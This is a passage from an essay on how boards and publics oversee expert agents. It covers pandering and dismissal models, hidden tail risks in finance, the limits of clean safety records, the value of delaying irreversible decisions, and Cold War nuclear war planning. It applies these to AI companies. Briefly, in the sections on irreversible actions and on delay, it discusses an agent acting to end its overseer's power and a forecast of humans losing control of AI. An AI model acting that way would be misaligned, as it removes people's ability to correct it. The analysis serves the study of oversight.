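| The public itself | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| An official it can't dismiss | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| A removable official, q = 0, δ above 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.30 |
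| A removable official, q = 0, δ below 1 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 1.44 |
| A removable official, enough feedback | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.70 |

So without feedback, the power to dismiss is worth very little here when officials don't care much about their jobs, and makes things worse when they do. (An official cares more about getting a very important decision right, which lowers δ for that decision.)

The threat of dismissal can also discourage officials from becoming informed. Suppose an official values a right decision at 1, initially knows no more than the public, and can find out which action is right through effort equivalent to a loss of 0.3. Without this information, the official would take the popular action and be wrong 40% of the time. The information is therefore worth 0.4 to an official with a secure job, who will make the effort. Now suppose the official would lose the job for acting on an unpopular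 answer, and values keeping it at 0.5. The 40% chance of an unpopular answer creates an expected loss of 0.2, which reduces the value of the information to 0.2, so the official doesn't make the effort. Maskin and Tirole conclude that highly technical decisions may be better left to people with secure jobs.

### How much feedback is enough

With some chance of feedback, an official has to consider what the public may find out. Take one with the wrong aims, and suppose the public keeps its official unless it learns that the decision was wrong. If the official does the right thing, the reward is a certain second term, worth δ. Doing the wrong thing brings 1 immediately and a second term only if the public learns nothing, which has probability 1 − q. The official therefore behaves well if

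δ > 1 + δ(1 − q), which simplifies to δq > 1.

In the example, δ = 2.7, so q must exceed 1/2.7, or about 0.37. With q = 0.3, misbehaving is worth 1 + 0.7 × 2.7 = 2.89, which is more than 2.7. With q = 0.5 it is worth only 2.35. So once the public has better than a 37% chance of learning the truth in time, there is an equilibrium in which even officials with the wrong aims act well. (An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing course alone.)

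Pandering disappears at a slightly lower level. Suppose an official has the right aims and knows that the unpopular action is right, but the public distrusts unpopular decisions unless it learns that they were correct. An official who takes the popular action wins a second term only if the public learns nothing, so that action is worth δ(1 − q). An official who takes the right action gains 1 now and wins a second term only if the public learns the truth, so that action is worth 1 + δq. All officials can therefore keep pandering as long as δ(1 − 2q) is at least 1. When δ is 2.7, this holds for q up to about 0.31. Just above that level, officials with the right aims do what is right, and those with the wrong aims do so only some of the time.

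Making the job more valuable lowers the feedback needed for good conduct, but pandering can remain possible too. With δ = 10, good conduct is possible once q exceeds 0.1, while pandering remains possible until q reaches 0.45. Between these levels either can happen, depending on how officials expect the public to treat an unpopular decision when no news arrives. A very well-paid chief executive may therefore need more reassurance than a modestly paid one that the board will tolerate unpopular decisions.

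An overseer can raise q by waiting, because q depends on how quickly news arrives. To extend the model to yearly periods, suppose a board has a 20% chance each year of finding out whether a decision was right, and the official discounts the future by 10% a year. If the board decides after one year whether to keep the official, δq is 0.54, which is too low. After three years it is 1.07, and the threat works. After ten years it has fallen to 0.93, because the official no longer cares enough about such a distant reward. Waiting also leaves an official with bad aims in charge for longer.

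The result has two limits. Perfect discipline hides what officials want, which is why the second-period figure in the last row of the table is only 0.70. Maskin and Tirole also say in a footnote that perfect conduct depends on there being only two periods. If new officials keep arriving, those with the wrong aims behave well only part of the time, even when δq is above 1. The figure of 0.37 is therefore best read as an illustration of how feedback and the value of a job combine, and a real overseer would probably need more than that.

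### Accountability that makes conduct worse

Officials may pander even when everyone knows they have the right aims. *Leadership and Pandering* (2001), by the political scientists Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts, models voters who want a competent leader but can't tell how competent the present one is. Whether a leader panders depends partly on the challenger's strength and partly on how likely voters are to learn a decision's consequences before the election. An article by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2011) describes an "asymmetric burden of proof", in which an unpopular decision needs more evidence in its favour than a popular one.

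In an example from Gersen and Stephenson's *Over-Accountability* (2014), voters think there is a 60% chance that a new regulation is a good idea. Half of politicians are experts who always know whether it is, and the rest get it right 75% of the time. If they all did what they thought best, experts would regulate 60% of the time and the others 55%. Voters who saw a politician regulate would therefore raise their estimate that he was an expert from 50% to 52%, and lower it to 47% if he didn't. A less able politician who cares enough about this small difference will sometimes regulate against his own judgement.

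The same concern for reputation can have the opposite effect. Suppose ordinary measures are right 80% of the time and drastic ones 20%, and only the half of leaders who are experts can tell which a situation requires. If everyone acted honestly, only experts would take drastic measures, so taking them would show that a leader was an expert. Non-experts then have a reason to take them too, which Gersen and Stephenson call *posturing*. If non-experts took drastic measures at random a fifth of the time, they would look just like experts, and the share of right decisions would fall from 90% to 84%.

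Gersen and Stephenson also explain why officials persist with failing policies. For example, an administrator thinks there is a 60% chance that the government should keep running a service itself. The administrator then gets evidence, of a kind that is right 80% of the time, that a private company would do better. This raises the chance that privatisation is right from 40% to 73%, so the administrator privatises the service. Later evidence of the same quality points the other way, which takes the chance back to 40%, so the administrator should reverse the decision. But real experts get it right the first time, so an administrator who reverses the decision admits to not being an expert.

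Worries about an agent's loyalties can have a similar effect. In another of their examples, half of transport secretaries secretly serve the car industry and always oppose regulation. An honest secretary can therefore prove their honesty by requiring cameras in new cars, and may do so even when the cameras aren't worth the cost. The share of right decisions falls from 75% to 50%, although the president can now tell exactly which secretaries to keep. A safety reviewer whom directors suspect of being too close to the engineers has the same reason to block a harmless project.

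The evidence that these theoretical possibilities matter in practice is less precise. Gersen and Stephenson cite studies finding that elected judges pass harsher sentences shortly before an election than just after one. This shows that elections affect what judges do, but Gersen and Stephenson acknowledge that the earlier sentences could be too harsh or the later ones too lenient. Work by Canes-Wrone and Shotts, reported by Newswise in 2004, found that presidents with unusually high or low approval ratings were the most willing to take unpopular positions. That fits the theory, since a president who is sure to win or lose gains little by pandering, but these presidents may also differ from other presidents in ways besides their approval ratings.

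Gersen and Stephenson discuss giving such decisions to officials with more secure jobs and, in some cases, making the decisions less visible. Both reduce the temptation to act for show, but they weaken control over officials with the wrong aims. Giving the overseer better information avoids that trade-off.

### What an evaluator has to see

Maskin and Tirole point out that independent evaluators can raise q. Their example is the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. Suppose a board alone would learn the truth about a decision 20% of the time, and an evaluator can establish it in 40% of the remaining cases. Then q rises from 0.20 to 0.52, well above the 0.37 in the example. Better feedback may also improve the pool of candidates, because it makes the job more attractive to people with the right aims and less attractive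 to others.

Evaluators make mistakes, which raises the amount of feedback required. If the board gets a verdict with probability q, the verdict is correct with probability r, and the board follows it, the condition for good conduct becomes

δq(2r − 1) > 1.

In another extension of the model, with δ = 2.7 and an evaluator who is right 80% of the time, q has to exceed 0.62. If the evaluator is right less than about 69% of the time, even a verdict on every decision isn't enough, because too many bad officials escape and too many good ones lose their jobs. The evaluator therefore needs expertise, and the board has to judge whether the evaluator has it.

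The evaluator's job should not depend on pleasing the board. Maskin and Tirole suggest that an evaluator who had to seek re-election might also pander, and would then do little to expose pandering by others. But Gersen and Stephenson note that overseers can't dismiss a secure evaluator who is often wrong. They also note that an evaluator with no power to block a decision may have less reason to study it carefully.

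What the evaluator reports matters as much as who the evaluator is. Gersen and Stephenson distinguish between revealing what an official decided and revealing how the decision turned out. Revealing outcomes usually improves conduct, but revealing decisions can make it worse, because an official whose every choice is visible has more reason to choose what looks good. For example, an evaluator who tells a board only that the staff cancelled an experiment encourages them to cancel experiments whether or not they are dangerous.

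Reporting only some of the results can also do harm. If a project's benefits come quickly and its costs appear later, and the evaluator can measure only the benefits, the report will give staff an incentive to ignore the costs. This is Holmström and Milgrom's problem again, with the misleading measure coming from the evaluator.

Before the board decides whether to keep an expert, an evaluator must see enough of the consequences of the expert's decision to judge whether it was right. If the important consequences come later, the evaluator can only examine what the expert knew, which options the expert rejected and why. At an AI company, an outside evaluator would need the original test results and internal discussions to do this, because a summary written by the experts would let them control what the board learns.

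## Irreversible actions and rare disasters

Some decisions leave an overseer with no usable result to judge. This can happen for four different reasons, and each disables different levers.

The result may come too late for the overseer to use. Suppose an official approves a building material that is found thirty years later to cause cancer. The official has retired by then, so the overseer cannot base a bonus or a dismissal on the outcome. It can still appoint careful people and refuse to fund what it distrusts, because neither requires knowing the result.

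A disaster may also be too rare to learn from. Most dams stand for decades anyway, so an inspector who never leaves the office will usually have the same record as a diligent one. The results arrive on time but hardly distinguish the two, so rewards and dismissals based on them depend little on how diligent an inspector is. A candidate's clean record is also of little use to overseers when they make appointments.

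Sometimes nobody can judge a decision by its results, no matter how long they wait. If a board cancels an experiment because it might be dangerous, it may never find out whether the danger was real.

Finally, the act may remove the overseer's power to respond. When a general overthrows a parliament, its members know at once what has happened and that it is bad, but they can no longer dismiss the general or stop the army's pay. Their only means of control came before the coup, when they could have chosen a different general or given this one fewer troops.

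Irreversibility alone does not have these effects. If a property manager demolishes a medieval hall, nobody can restore it, but the owners find out at once, know what they have lost and can dismiss the manager. Fear of dismissal may deter managers from demolishing other halls.

### When the decision is worth more than the job

The threat of dismissal can fail even when the overseer learns everything in time and keeps all its powers, because the agent may care more about the decision than about keeping the job.

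In their model of voters and officials, Maskin and Tirole briefly consider an unusually important decision, such as whether to go to war. If getting their way on it is worth G′ to the official, instead of the usual G, the value of staying in office relative to getting their way becomes

δ′ = β(G + R)/G′.

With the earlier values (β = 0.9, G = 1, R = 2), an ordinary decision gives a ratio of 2.7. If G′ = 10, the ratio δ′ falls to 0.27. Good conduct requires δ′q to exceed 1. The feedback probability q can't be more than 1, so the threat of dismissal doesn't deter the official even if the public is certain to learn the truth. An official with the wrong aims gains 10 by doing the wrong thing and loses a second term worth 2.7. For dismissal to deter the official when feedback is certain, the value of holding office (R) would have to rise from 2 to more than 10. With a 50% chance of feedback, it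 would have to exceed 21.

The formula comes from Maskin and Tirole, as does the observation, in a footnote, that feedback doesn't change an official's first decision when the ratio is below 1. The numbers are invented, and the application to irreversible actions is an inference, because their official always faces a vote afterwards. If the act also protects the agent from dismissal, the threat of dismissal has no effect, because the agent gets the 10 and keeps the 2.7 as well. Making the job more valuable doesn't help in that case.

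Maskin and Tirole conclude that the most important decisions should go to elected officials rather than to officials the public can't remove. Officials who care a great deal about a decision are less likely to pander, and the public can learn from it whom to keep. But the power to remove officials doesn't improve the important decision itself. Suppose 70% of officials share the public's aims and feedback is certain. In the first period, removable and unremovable officials both make the right choice 70% of the time. Removable officials do better only in the second period, when the figures are 91% and 70%. If both decisions matter equally, the totals are 1.61 and 1.40. If the first matters ten times as much, they are 7.91 and 7.70, and if there is no second decision, they are the same.

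Maskin and Tirole acknowledge that the benefit of removing officials shrinks as the first decision becomes more important, and that the public may then do better to decide for itself. If the public would choose correctly 75% of the time, it should delegate when the two decisions matter equally (an expected payoff of 1.61 against 1.50) but not when the first matters ten times as much (7.91 against 8.25). A board could likewise take the gravest decisions itself, but only if it is more likely to be right than its agent is to share its aims, a condition that may be hard to meet on technical questions.

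They also recommend secure officials for technical decisions and for decisions with slow feedback. Releasing a very powerful AI system could be grave, technical and slow to judge, so their two recommendations conflict. In the model, it hardly matters which one the overseer follows, because an agent who cares enough about the decision will do as it pleases either way. The outcome then depends on whether the overseer chose an agent with the right aims.

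### Luck that looks like skill

Noe and Young describe a trader, McCoy, who takes a hidden risk that looks like skill. He manages $500 million, and his bonus is 20% of whatever he earns above the stock market's return. He puts all the money into shares that track the market. Once a year he sells options that entitle the buyers to his entire holding if the market falls below a certain level by the end of the month. The chance of this is one in twenty, so the buyers pay him about 5% of what the holding is worth, which he spends on more shares.

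In a typical year the options expire, McCoy beats the market by 5%, and he collects about $5 million. But each year he has a 5% chance of losing the whole fund. He has broken no law, and he can say afterwards that he took a reasonable risk. He may even believe he has a gift for spotting bargains.

It takes a very long time to tell such a trader from a good one. Suppose an investor thinks a manager is equally likely to be talented or merely taking hidden risks, and then sees the manager beat the market by 8% a year. Someone without talent can do this in any one year with probability 1/1.08, or 92.6%. If a talented manager never fails, the investor will be 95% sure of the manager's talent after t years, where

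0.926^t = 0.05/0.95.

The answer is about 38 years. Ten good years in a row raise the investor's confidence only from 50% to 68%.

Paying the bonus later makes little difference. If McCoy has to wait five years, he has a 77% chance of getting through them without a disaster. If he does, his fund will be 28% ahead of the market, and his 20% bonus will be 5.6% of the fund's original value. Five yearly bonuses would have given him 5%.

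*The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) proves that an unskilled manager can imitate any record of success. If a skilled manager makes investors M times as rich as an ordinary investment would, an unskilled one can produce the same yearly returns with probability 1/M. The table gives the imitator's chance of not being found out.

| Yearly gain over an ordinary investment | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
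|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |

More frequent reports wouldn't help investors, because the imitator can divide a year's risk into 365 small daily risks and have the same chance of surviving the year.

A deposit that managers forfeit if the fund fails would not work either. Suppose a skilled manager can earn an extra 3% a year for ten years, or 34% in total, and has to put down 100. The manager could have earned an extra 34 by investing the 100 privately, so would only run the fund for a fee of more than 34. The imitator has a 74% chance of earning the fee and a 26% chance of losing the deposit, so also comes out ahead on average if the fee is more than 34. Foster and Young show that any penalty that keeps out unskilled managers who don't mind risk also keeps out skilled ones.

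In a later article, *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, Foster and Young (2010) conclude that no pay scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones by their returns alone. Even if bonuses are delayed or taken back after losses, unskilled managers can still imitate skilled ones unless investors can also see the managers' positions and strategies.

An overseer therefore can't rely on good results alone. Someone has to read McCoy's list of options and understand what it implies.

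The proof relies on financial markets, where anyone can place a bet of exactly the right size. Engineers have no such market, so the percentages in the table don't apply to them. But an engineering team can skip a slow safety check to finish sooner, which also gives a steady, visible gain with a small chance of disaster. If an AI company releases every model a month before its rivals, its directors can't tell from the release dates whether it has better engineers or fewer checks.

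### Paying someone to prevent a disaster

Noe and Young also explain why it costs so much more to reward someone for preventing a disaster than for producing a success. They compare two employees whose effort the employer can't observe. A scientist can make an effort, at a personal cost equivalent to £10,000, that raises the chance of an invention worth £1 billion from zero to 1%. A bank's risk manager can take care, at the same personal cost, and remove a 1% chance that the bank, which is worth £1 billion, will collapse. Either effort is worth £10 million to the employer.

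The employer can motivate the scientist cheaply by promising £1 million for the invention. The employer has a 1% chance of having to pay, so the expected cost is £10,000.

The risk manager's pay has to depend on the bank's survival, which is 99% likely even without any care. If the manager gets p when the bank survives and nothing when it collapses, care is worthwhile only if

p − 10,000 ≥ 0.99p,

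which means that p must be at least £1 million. And since a careful manager's bank always survives, the bank always pays. It spends £1 million to get £10,000 worth of care.

An invention proves that the scientist made the effort, because it can't happen otherwise. Survival, however, is almost no evidence of care, because it is only about 1.01 times as likely with care as without it. A collapse would be strong evidence of neglect, but the bank can do little in response beyond withholding pay. Suing the manager wouldn't help much either, because the bank can't prove that neglect was the cause if there is even a 0.1% chance of collapse despite every care.

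Most people dislike large risks, which makes them cheaper to motivate. Noe and Young estimate that a manager with typical attitudes to risk would take care if paid about £330,000, which is still 33 times what the care costs. The bank could look for unusually cautious people, but the job most attracts people willing to take the money and gamble, and they have reason to hide it.

The bargain gets worse as the disaster gets rarer. If the chance of collapse is 0.1%, by the same arithmetic the bank would have to offer pay of £10 million for care that is worth only £1 million to it. With these figures, the bank would rather accept any risk below about 0.3%, although £10,000 worth of effort could remove it. A company's owners also can't lose more than the company is worth. If its product could do far more damage than that to other people, the owners will undervalue care even before they consider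 how to pay for it.

Armies have the same problem with sentries, since on most nights nobody attacks. American military law allows the death penalty for a sentry who sleeps on duty in wartime. Noe and Young think this is probably quite effective, but only because other people can see whether a sentry is asleep. The army can punish the neglect itself without waiting for an attack. An outsider would find it much harder to tell whether a risk manager is thinking hard or only appears to be.

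Noe and Young therefore place their hopes in monitoring and in a sense of duty towards customers and shareholders. Relying on a sense of duty costs far less than £1 million, but it means the employer again depends on selecting the right person. If nothing has gone wrong so far, the employer will find it hard to tell from the record whether they chose well.

### What a clean record proves

After n trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who reported operations with no deaths or complications. By this rule, a surgeon who has performed 300 operations without a death can rule out a death rate above 1%, but not one of 0.5%.

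The rule comes from the chance of n trials without a failure, which is (1 − r)^n if the failure rate is r. When this chance is below 5%, a clean record would be surprising, so r is probably lower. The chance is 5% when r is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The approximation is good for more than about 30 trials.

Testing requires an impractical number of trials when failures are rare. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) found that self-driving cars would need to drive millions and perhaps billions of miles to demonstrate their reliability. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than twelve years to cover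 that distance.

Boards have few trials to learn from. After 20 AI systems launched without a disaster, a board can be 95% confident only that the risk per launch is below about 14%. To be equally confident that the risk is below one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 launches without a disaster.

Even these limits hold only if every trial carries the same risk. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a safety engineers' mailing list, points out that we can be sure all the evidence is relevant only under "invariance of everything". New software or unfamiliar roads may change a car's failure rate, which makes the miles already driven weaker evidence. For an AI model, 3,000 tasks without a failure suggest a failure rate of at most about 0.1% on tasks like those. The rule gives no limit for a more capable successor, or for the same model's first chance to take an irreversible action.

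The limit is also not an estimate of the risk, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that using it as one to be conservative can backfire in later decisions. The article also finds that different ways of assuming no prior knowledge can give conflicting advice. For the 20 launches, two standard ways of doing this give average risks of 4.5% and 2.4%. The article recommends using everything known about the risk, including what people knew before the trials. This is sensible, since nobody launches a car or an AI model without some reason to think it safe. But an overseer who lacks expertise has to get those reasons from the experts, and when there are few trials, those reasons will largely determine the answer.

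### The value of waiting

An overseer who can't rely on correcting a mistake may be able to postpone the decision instead. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) showed that the chance to learn more strengthens the case for postponing an irreversible step, such as developing a natural area.

OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the argument with a forest that a government could clear for farming. Suppose the farmland would be worth 60 now and another 60 later. The forest is worth 20 now. Later it will be worth 160 if it turns out to contain valuable species and 10 if it doesn't, and the two are equally likely. (The numbers are invented.) The government's choices have these expected values:

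| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Clear it now | 60 + 60 | 120 |
| Preserve it for ever | 20 + 85 | 105 |
| Wait, then decide | 20 + ½ × 160 + ½ × 60 | 130 |

A government that compared only the first two would clear the forest. Waiting is worth 10 more, because the government can keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it otherwise. Economists call this gain the *quasi-option value*. It exists even if the government doesn't mind risk, but only if the government will learn something during the delay. Otherwise waiting is worth only 105, and the government should clear the forest at once. So delay is of little use when nobody will ever be able to tell whether the action is good.

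Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that irreversibility is a cost to weigh against the benefits, and that immediate development is sometimes right. If the farmland in the example were worth 90 now instead of 60, clearing the forest would bring 150 and the government shouldn't wait.

An overseer can use this argument without knowing much about the work, since it can withhold the money until later. But it does need to understand what the staff have learned in the meantime. If after a year it gets only a longer report that it can't follow, it has lost that time and is no better able to decide.

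### When only acting brings the information

Sometimes people can learn what they need to know only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of offshore oil, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a site contains enough oil. This strengthens the case for some development, but they think such cases are uncommon where the main uncertainty is about environmental damage. Biologists, for example, can study a forest's plants without anyone clearing it. Even when learning does require development, a small amount may be enough, such as a few exploratory wells.

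The economist Joshua Gans argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) that AI may resemble the oil field, because some harms appear only when people use it. Suppose an AI product brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but has a 30% chance of being harmful, in which case it does damage of 4 per period. The first period's expected value is 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2. But if everyone uses the product in that period, people discover any harm and can stop. The second period's expected value is then 0.7 × 1, or 0.63 after a 10% discount, which makes the total 0.43. Adopting the product quickly is therefore worthwhile, despite the expected loss in the first period.

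If people can't stop using the product, the second period is as bad as the first and the total is −0.38. This restores much of the case for caution. In Gans's model, the chance of noticing a harm equals the share of people who use the product, so a limited release can be a good compromise. If the chance of harm is 20% and nobody can stop using the product, the best first step is to release it to about 69% of people.

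Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, likewise find that society should adopt a risky technology gradually if it can learn about the dangers over time. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) similarly recommends that businesses run a small trial of an AI system before paying for the full system. It adds that deciding in stages keeps an option open only if the business can actually stop and its losses are limited.

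World-altering actions often fail that test. A company can offer a chatbot to 1% of its customers, but it can't first try a small version of an action that ends its board's power to stop it. Gans is mainly concerned with more ordinary harms, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which people can notice and respond to.

### When delay is also dangerous

Waiting can do permanent damage too. The OECD chapter discusses the argument that governments should postpone action on global warming until the science improves. Governments that act too early may spend money they can't recover, but the warming that happens while they wait may also be permanent. A government therefore can't choose safely just by avoiding the irreversible option, because both options may be irreversible.

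AI developers may face the same dilemma. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) distinguishes the danger of advancing to a stronger model from the danger of running existing ones. A pause prevents the first danger while it lasts, but existing models keep running. A company that only slows down eventually takes the same steps and spends more months exposed to its existing models. Extra time makes people safer only if safety researchers use it to reduce the danger.

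A rival may also limit how long a developer can wait. Gan's scenario takes its figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which estimates that the closest rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped. In the scenario, development at full speed would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control. If the leader used that year to delay, development could take 30 months.

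In the same scenario, safety research has to cut the final model's danger by a factor of 57 to keep the monthly risk below a fixed ceiling. This would take at least 17.2 months, even if the company gave all its computing power to safety. If the research were half as productive, it would take more than 34 months, and the company couldn't both stay under the ceiling and keep its lead. These figures rest on forecasters' judgements, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

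The best time to pause is also uncertain. Research on later models may be more productive because they are closer to the dangerous ones, but a late pause does nothing about the risks a company has already taken. In Gan's scenario, doing the safety research first and then developing at the original pace reduces the chance of catastrophe to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI over five years, including all the value from the first two.

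## Nuclear war planning, where results were never observed

From 1960 until the end of the Cold War, a military staff in Omaha, Nebraska, worked out in detail how the United States would fight a nuclear war. Presidents appointed the generals and Congress paid for the weapons, but nobody ever carried out the plan. Two of the conditions under which overseers cannot rely on results therefore applied. There was no outcome to evaluate, and a war that tested the plan might have left no government to dismiss the planners.

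Overseers also couldn't judge the plan by whether peace held. If 1,000 weapons would have deterred the Soviet Union as well as 12,000, peace was equally likely under a sensible plan and an absurd one, which is another case of observational equivalence. Tannenwald (2020), in *Reining in Nuclear War Planners*, mentions a scholar who called nuclear strategy the "imaginary science".

### The first integrated plan

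In August 1960 Thomas Gates, President Eisenhower's defense secretary, wanted a single war plan for all the services. He wanted the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers and missiles, to choose the targets and write the plan. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, wanted more flexibility for regional commanders. Eisenhower rejected Burke's arguments and insisted on a single, rigid plan, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*.

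General Thomas Power, the commander of SAC, also became director of the new Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff. Air Force officers held every key post except deputy director, and almost all of them kept their jobs at SAC, as Burke complained that December in *Memorandum From Burke to Flag and General Officers*. Most of the people working out how many weapons the country needed therefore worked for the command that would receive them.

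In about four months they produced the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, or SIOP-62. The journalist Fred Kaplan reports in *The Illogic of Nuclear Escalation* (2022) that it called for launching the whole arsenal of 3,423 weapons at 1,043 targets in the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China. The plan called for this even if the Soviet Union had invaded an American ally without using nuclear weapons. SAC estimated that the attack would kill 275 million people.

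The number of weapons depended heavily on how certain the planners wanted to be of destroying each target. They required a 97% chance for seven targets, 95% for 213, 90% for 592 and 80% for 715. To take an invented figure, if one weapon had a 70% chance of destroying its target, two would have a 91% chance (1 − 0.3² = 0.91) and three a 97.3% chance. Raising the requirement from 90% to 95% would therefore mean using three weapons instead of two. Burke made the same point in his memorandum about the "flat part of the curve", where each extra weapon adds little. He also noted that the length of the target list would largely determine how many weapons the country bought in future.

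### Kistiakowsky's review

George Rathjens, a scientist who took part in the first outside check, recalled that the Navy had instigated it (*War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with George Rathjens*, American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986). The Navy feared that the Air Force would use the plan to gain an advantage over it. Eisenhower sent his science adviser, the chemist George Kistiakowsky, who spent 3–5 November 1960 in briefings with the planners.

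Kistiakowsky, in *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower*, reported that the staff were following their directives, which rested on a decision Eisenhower had approved. He thought the plan was the best that could be expected in the circumstances and recommended putting it into effect. But he also recommended reviewing the directives and the planners' procedures before they wrote the next plan.

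Kistiakowsky was unimpressed by the planners' claims to objectivity. They had emphasized their computer calculations, but so many steps relied on judgment that the calculations seemed to him "of very secondary importance". In two important parts of the plan, the staff ran the calculations and then redid the work by judgment. He thought this did little harm while there were weapons to spare, but that if the planners used the same methods for the smaller force that might survive a Soviet attack, they might assign weapons inefficiently and so produce false "evidence" that the country needed more.

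Rathjens told the broadcaster WGBH that the group had found a lot of overkill, and that Eisenhower was visibly upset to hear it. Eisenhower reportedly said later that the plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me". The National Security Archive, a research group that gets secret documents declassified, includes the remark in its 2004 release *U.S. Nuclear War Plans A "Hazard to Ourselves as Well as Our Enemy"*. The planners' standards required three 80-kiloton weapons to destroy a city the size of Nagasaki, which one weapon of about 22 kilotons had devastated in 1945.

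The plan still went ahead. Gates, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the services) and the regional commanders met in Omaha on 1–2 December. According to Burke, they approved the plan on the strength of Power's presentation, without studying it and before the target list was available. Nearly all the questions came from Gates and naval officers. The commanders agreed that the plan was better than its predecessors, and in Aghion and Tirole's model that belief is why an uninformed board approves whatever its staff proposes.

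### What McNamara asked for

Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defense secretary, heard a briefing on the plan within days of taking office in 1961 and was appalled. He wanted a president to be able to hold weapons in reserve, spare cities, and avoid striking countries that were not fighting. SAC's secret *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (Strategic Air Command, 1964) records that Power responded by repeatedly telling the Joint Chiefs that the old guidance was good enough for the next plan. The Atlantic and Pacific commands disagreed, and their representatives on Power's staff protested that the methods had hardly changed.

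New guidance finally arrived on 30 October 1961. It divided the targets into three groups: nuclear forces, other military targets outside cities, and military, industrial and government targets in cities. A president could choose among five options. Two were for striking first, on warning of a Soviet attack, and three for responding once an attack was under way. Only the fifth option included the targets in cities. The finished plan, SIOP-63, allowed as many as 4,000 courses of action.

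McNamara had changed the structure of the plan, but not its scale. The guidance required a 90% expectation of severe damage to bomber bases, missile sites and similar targets. It set no upper limit on damage and required the planners to meet the plan's objectives as fully as the available forces allowed. William Burr (2007), in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*, notes that the planners assigned about 80 weapons to the Moscow area. Burr thinks such damage goals explain why historians such as David Alan Rosenberg have emphasized overkill so much.

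The guidance set a limit on radioactive fallout in friendly and neutral countries, but the plan exceeded it under some conditions. The Joint Chiefs approved the plan anyway in June 1962. They asked the planners to keep trying to meet the limit, and had their own staff re-examine it. McNamara, who had seen a presentation of part of the plan, later praised Power and his staff.

War games were the closest thing to a test of the plan, and Power gained more control over them too. In August 1961 the Navy sent him the results of its own game. He objected that civilian organisations had taken part and might have compromised secrets, though the Navy was confident they had not. He stopped his staff's games between teams of officers, had the material destroyed, and asked the Joint Chiefs to have other commands stop games involving SAC's forces. The Chiefs let commanders keep evaluating the parts of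 the plan that concerned them, but barred civilian contractors. Burke had wanted a group in Washington to run the games, because letting the planners test their own plan "smacks of their inspecting themselves".

### Budgets and later guidance

McNamara had more success using the budget, at least at first. The generals wanted 2,000 intercontinental missiles and accepted a limit of 1,000 only in return for permission to put several warheads on each missile. Over the next decade, Kaplan reports, they deployed 550 missiles with three warheads each and 500 with one, for a total of 2,150 warheads. McNamara had limited the number of missiles, which was easy to count, and the generals increased what each could do. An AI company's board would have the same difficulty if it limited the number of training runs but not the computing power used in each.

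Later administrations kept asking for smaller attacks. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, complained that it was immoral to have no option except killing 80 million people. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger announced a policy of limited nuclear options, but by Kaplan's account even the most limited would have used a couple of hundred weapons. According to Burr, usable limited options became available in the late 1970s and early 1980s, about a decade after Nixon first asked for them.

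Perkovich (2020), in *The Bomb Still Ticks*, a review of Kaplan's history of the subject, describes a recurring pattern. A new president learns how many people the plan would kill, is shocked, and orders changes. The president often believes the changes have worked, but the next one discovers that the operational plans are still too destructive. Nolan (1989), in *Guardians of the Arsenal*, likewise concluded that nuclear strategy had not really changed, despite successive presidents' efforts.

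### The Miller review

In 1989 Dick Cheney, the new defense secretary, received his own briefing and invited Franklin Miller, a civilian analyst who advised him on nuclear strategy. Miller had read the official documents on limited options and noticed that the briefing didn't mention any. Both men also noticed that the plan assigned 725 weapons to the Soviet transport network. Cheney asked the SAC general giving the briefing why, but never got an answer. He sent Miller to Omaha and told SAC to let him see everything.

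Kaplan, relying almost entirely on interviews, describes what Miller and his staff found. The planners had aimed 69 warheads at one missile-defence site near Moscow because it had 68 interceptors, SAC's analysts thought each was likely to shoot down a warhead, and the rules demanded near-certain destruction. American inspectors later found that the defences didn't work at all. To destroy the Soviet tank army, the planners had targeted the tanks, the factory that made them, the steel mill that supplied the factory, the plant that processed the mill's ore and the mine that produced it. Some of SAC's analysts had already pointed out that hitting a few central links would cripple such a chain.

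Each of these assignments followed from some rule, but nobody was responsible for asking whether they made sense together. One of Miller's assistants asked an officer on the planning staff whether SAC could still do its job if a treaty reduced its weapons. The officer replied that the staff did not do that kind of analysis and were not allowed to. They aimed the weapons SAC had at the targets on the list. Tannenwald reports that as late as 1990, SAC's commander told Congress he needed 10,000 weapons because he had 10,000 targets.

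Cheney then had Miller and officers from the Joint Chiefs' staff go through every weapon and every target. They concluded that the military could carry out the existing policy with 5,888 weapons instead of roughly 12,000. After the Soviet Union collapsed, they reduced the number to about 2,200.

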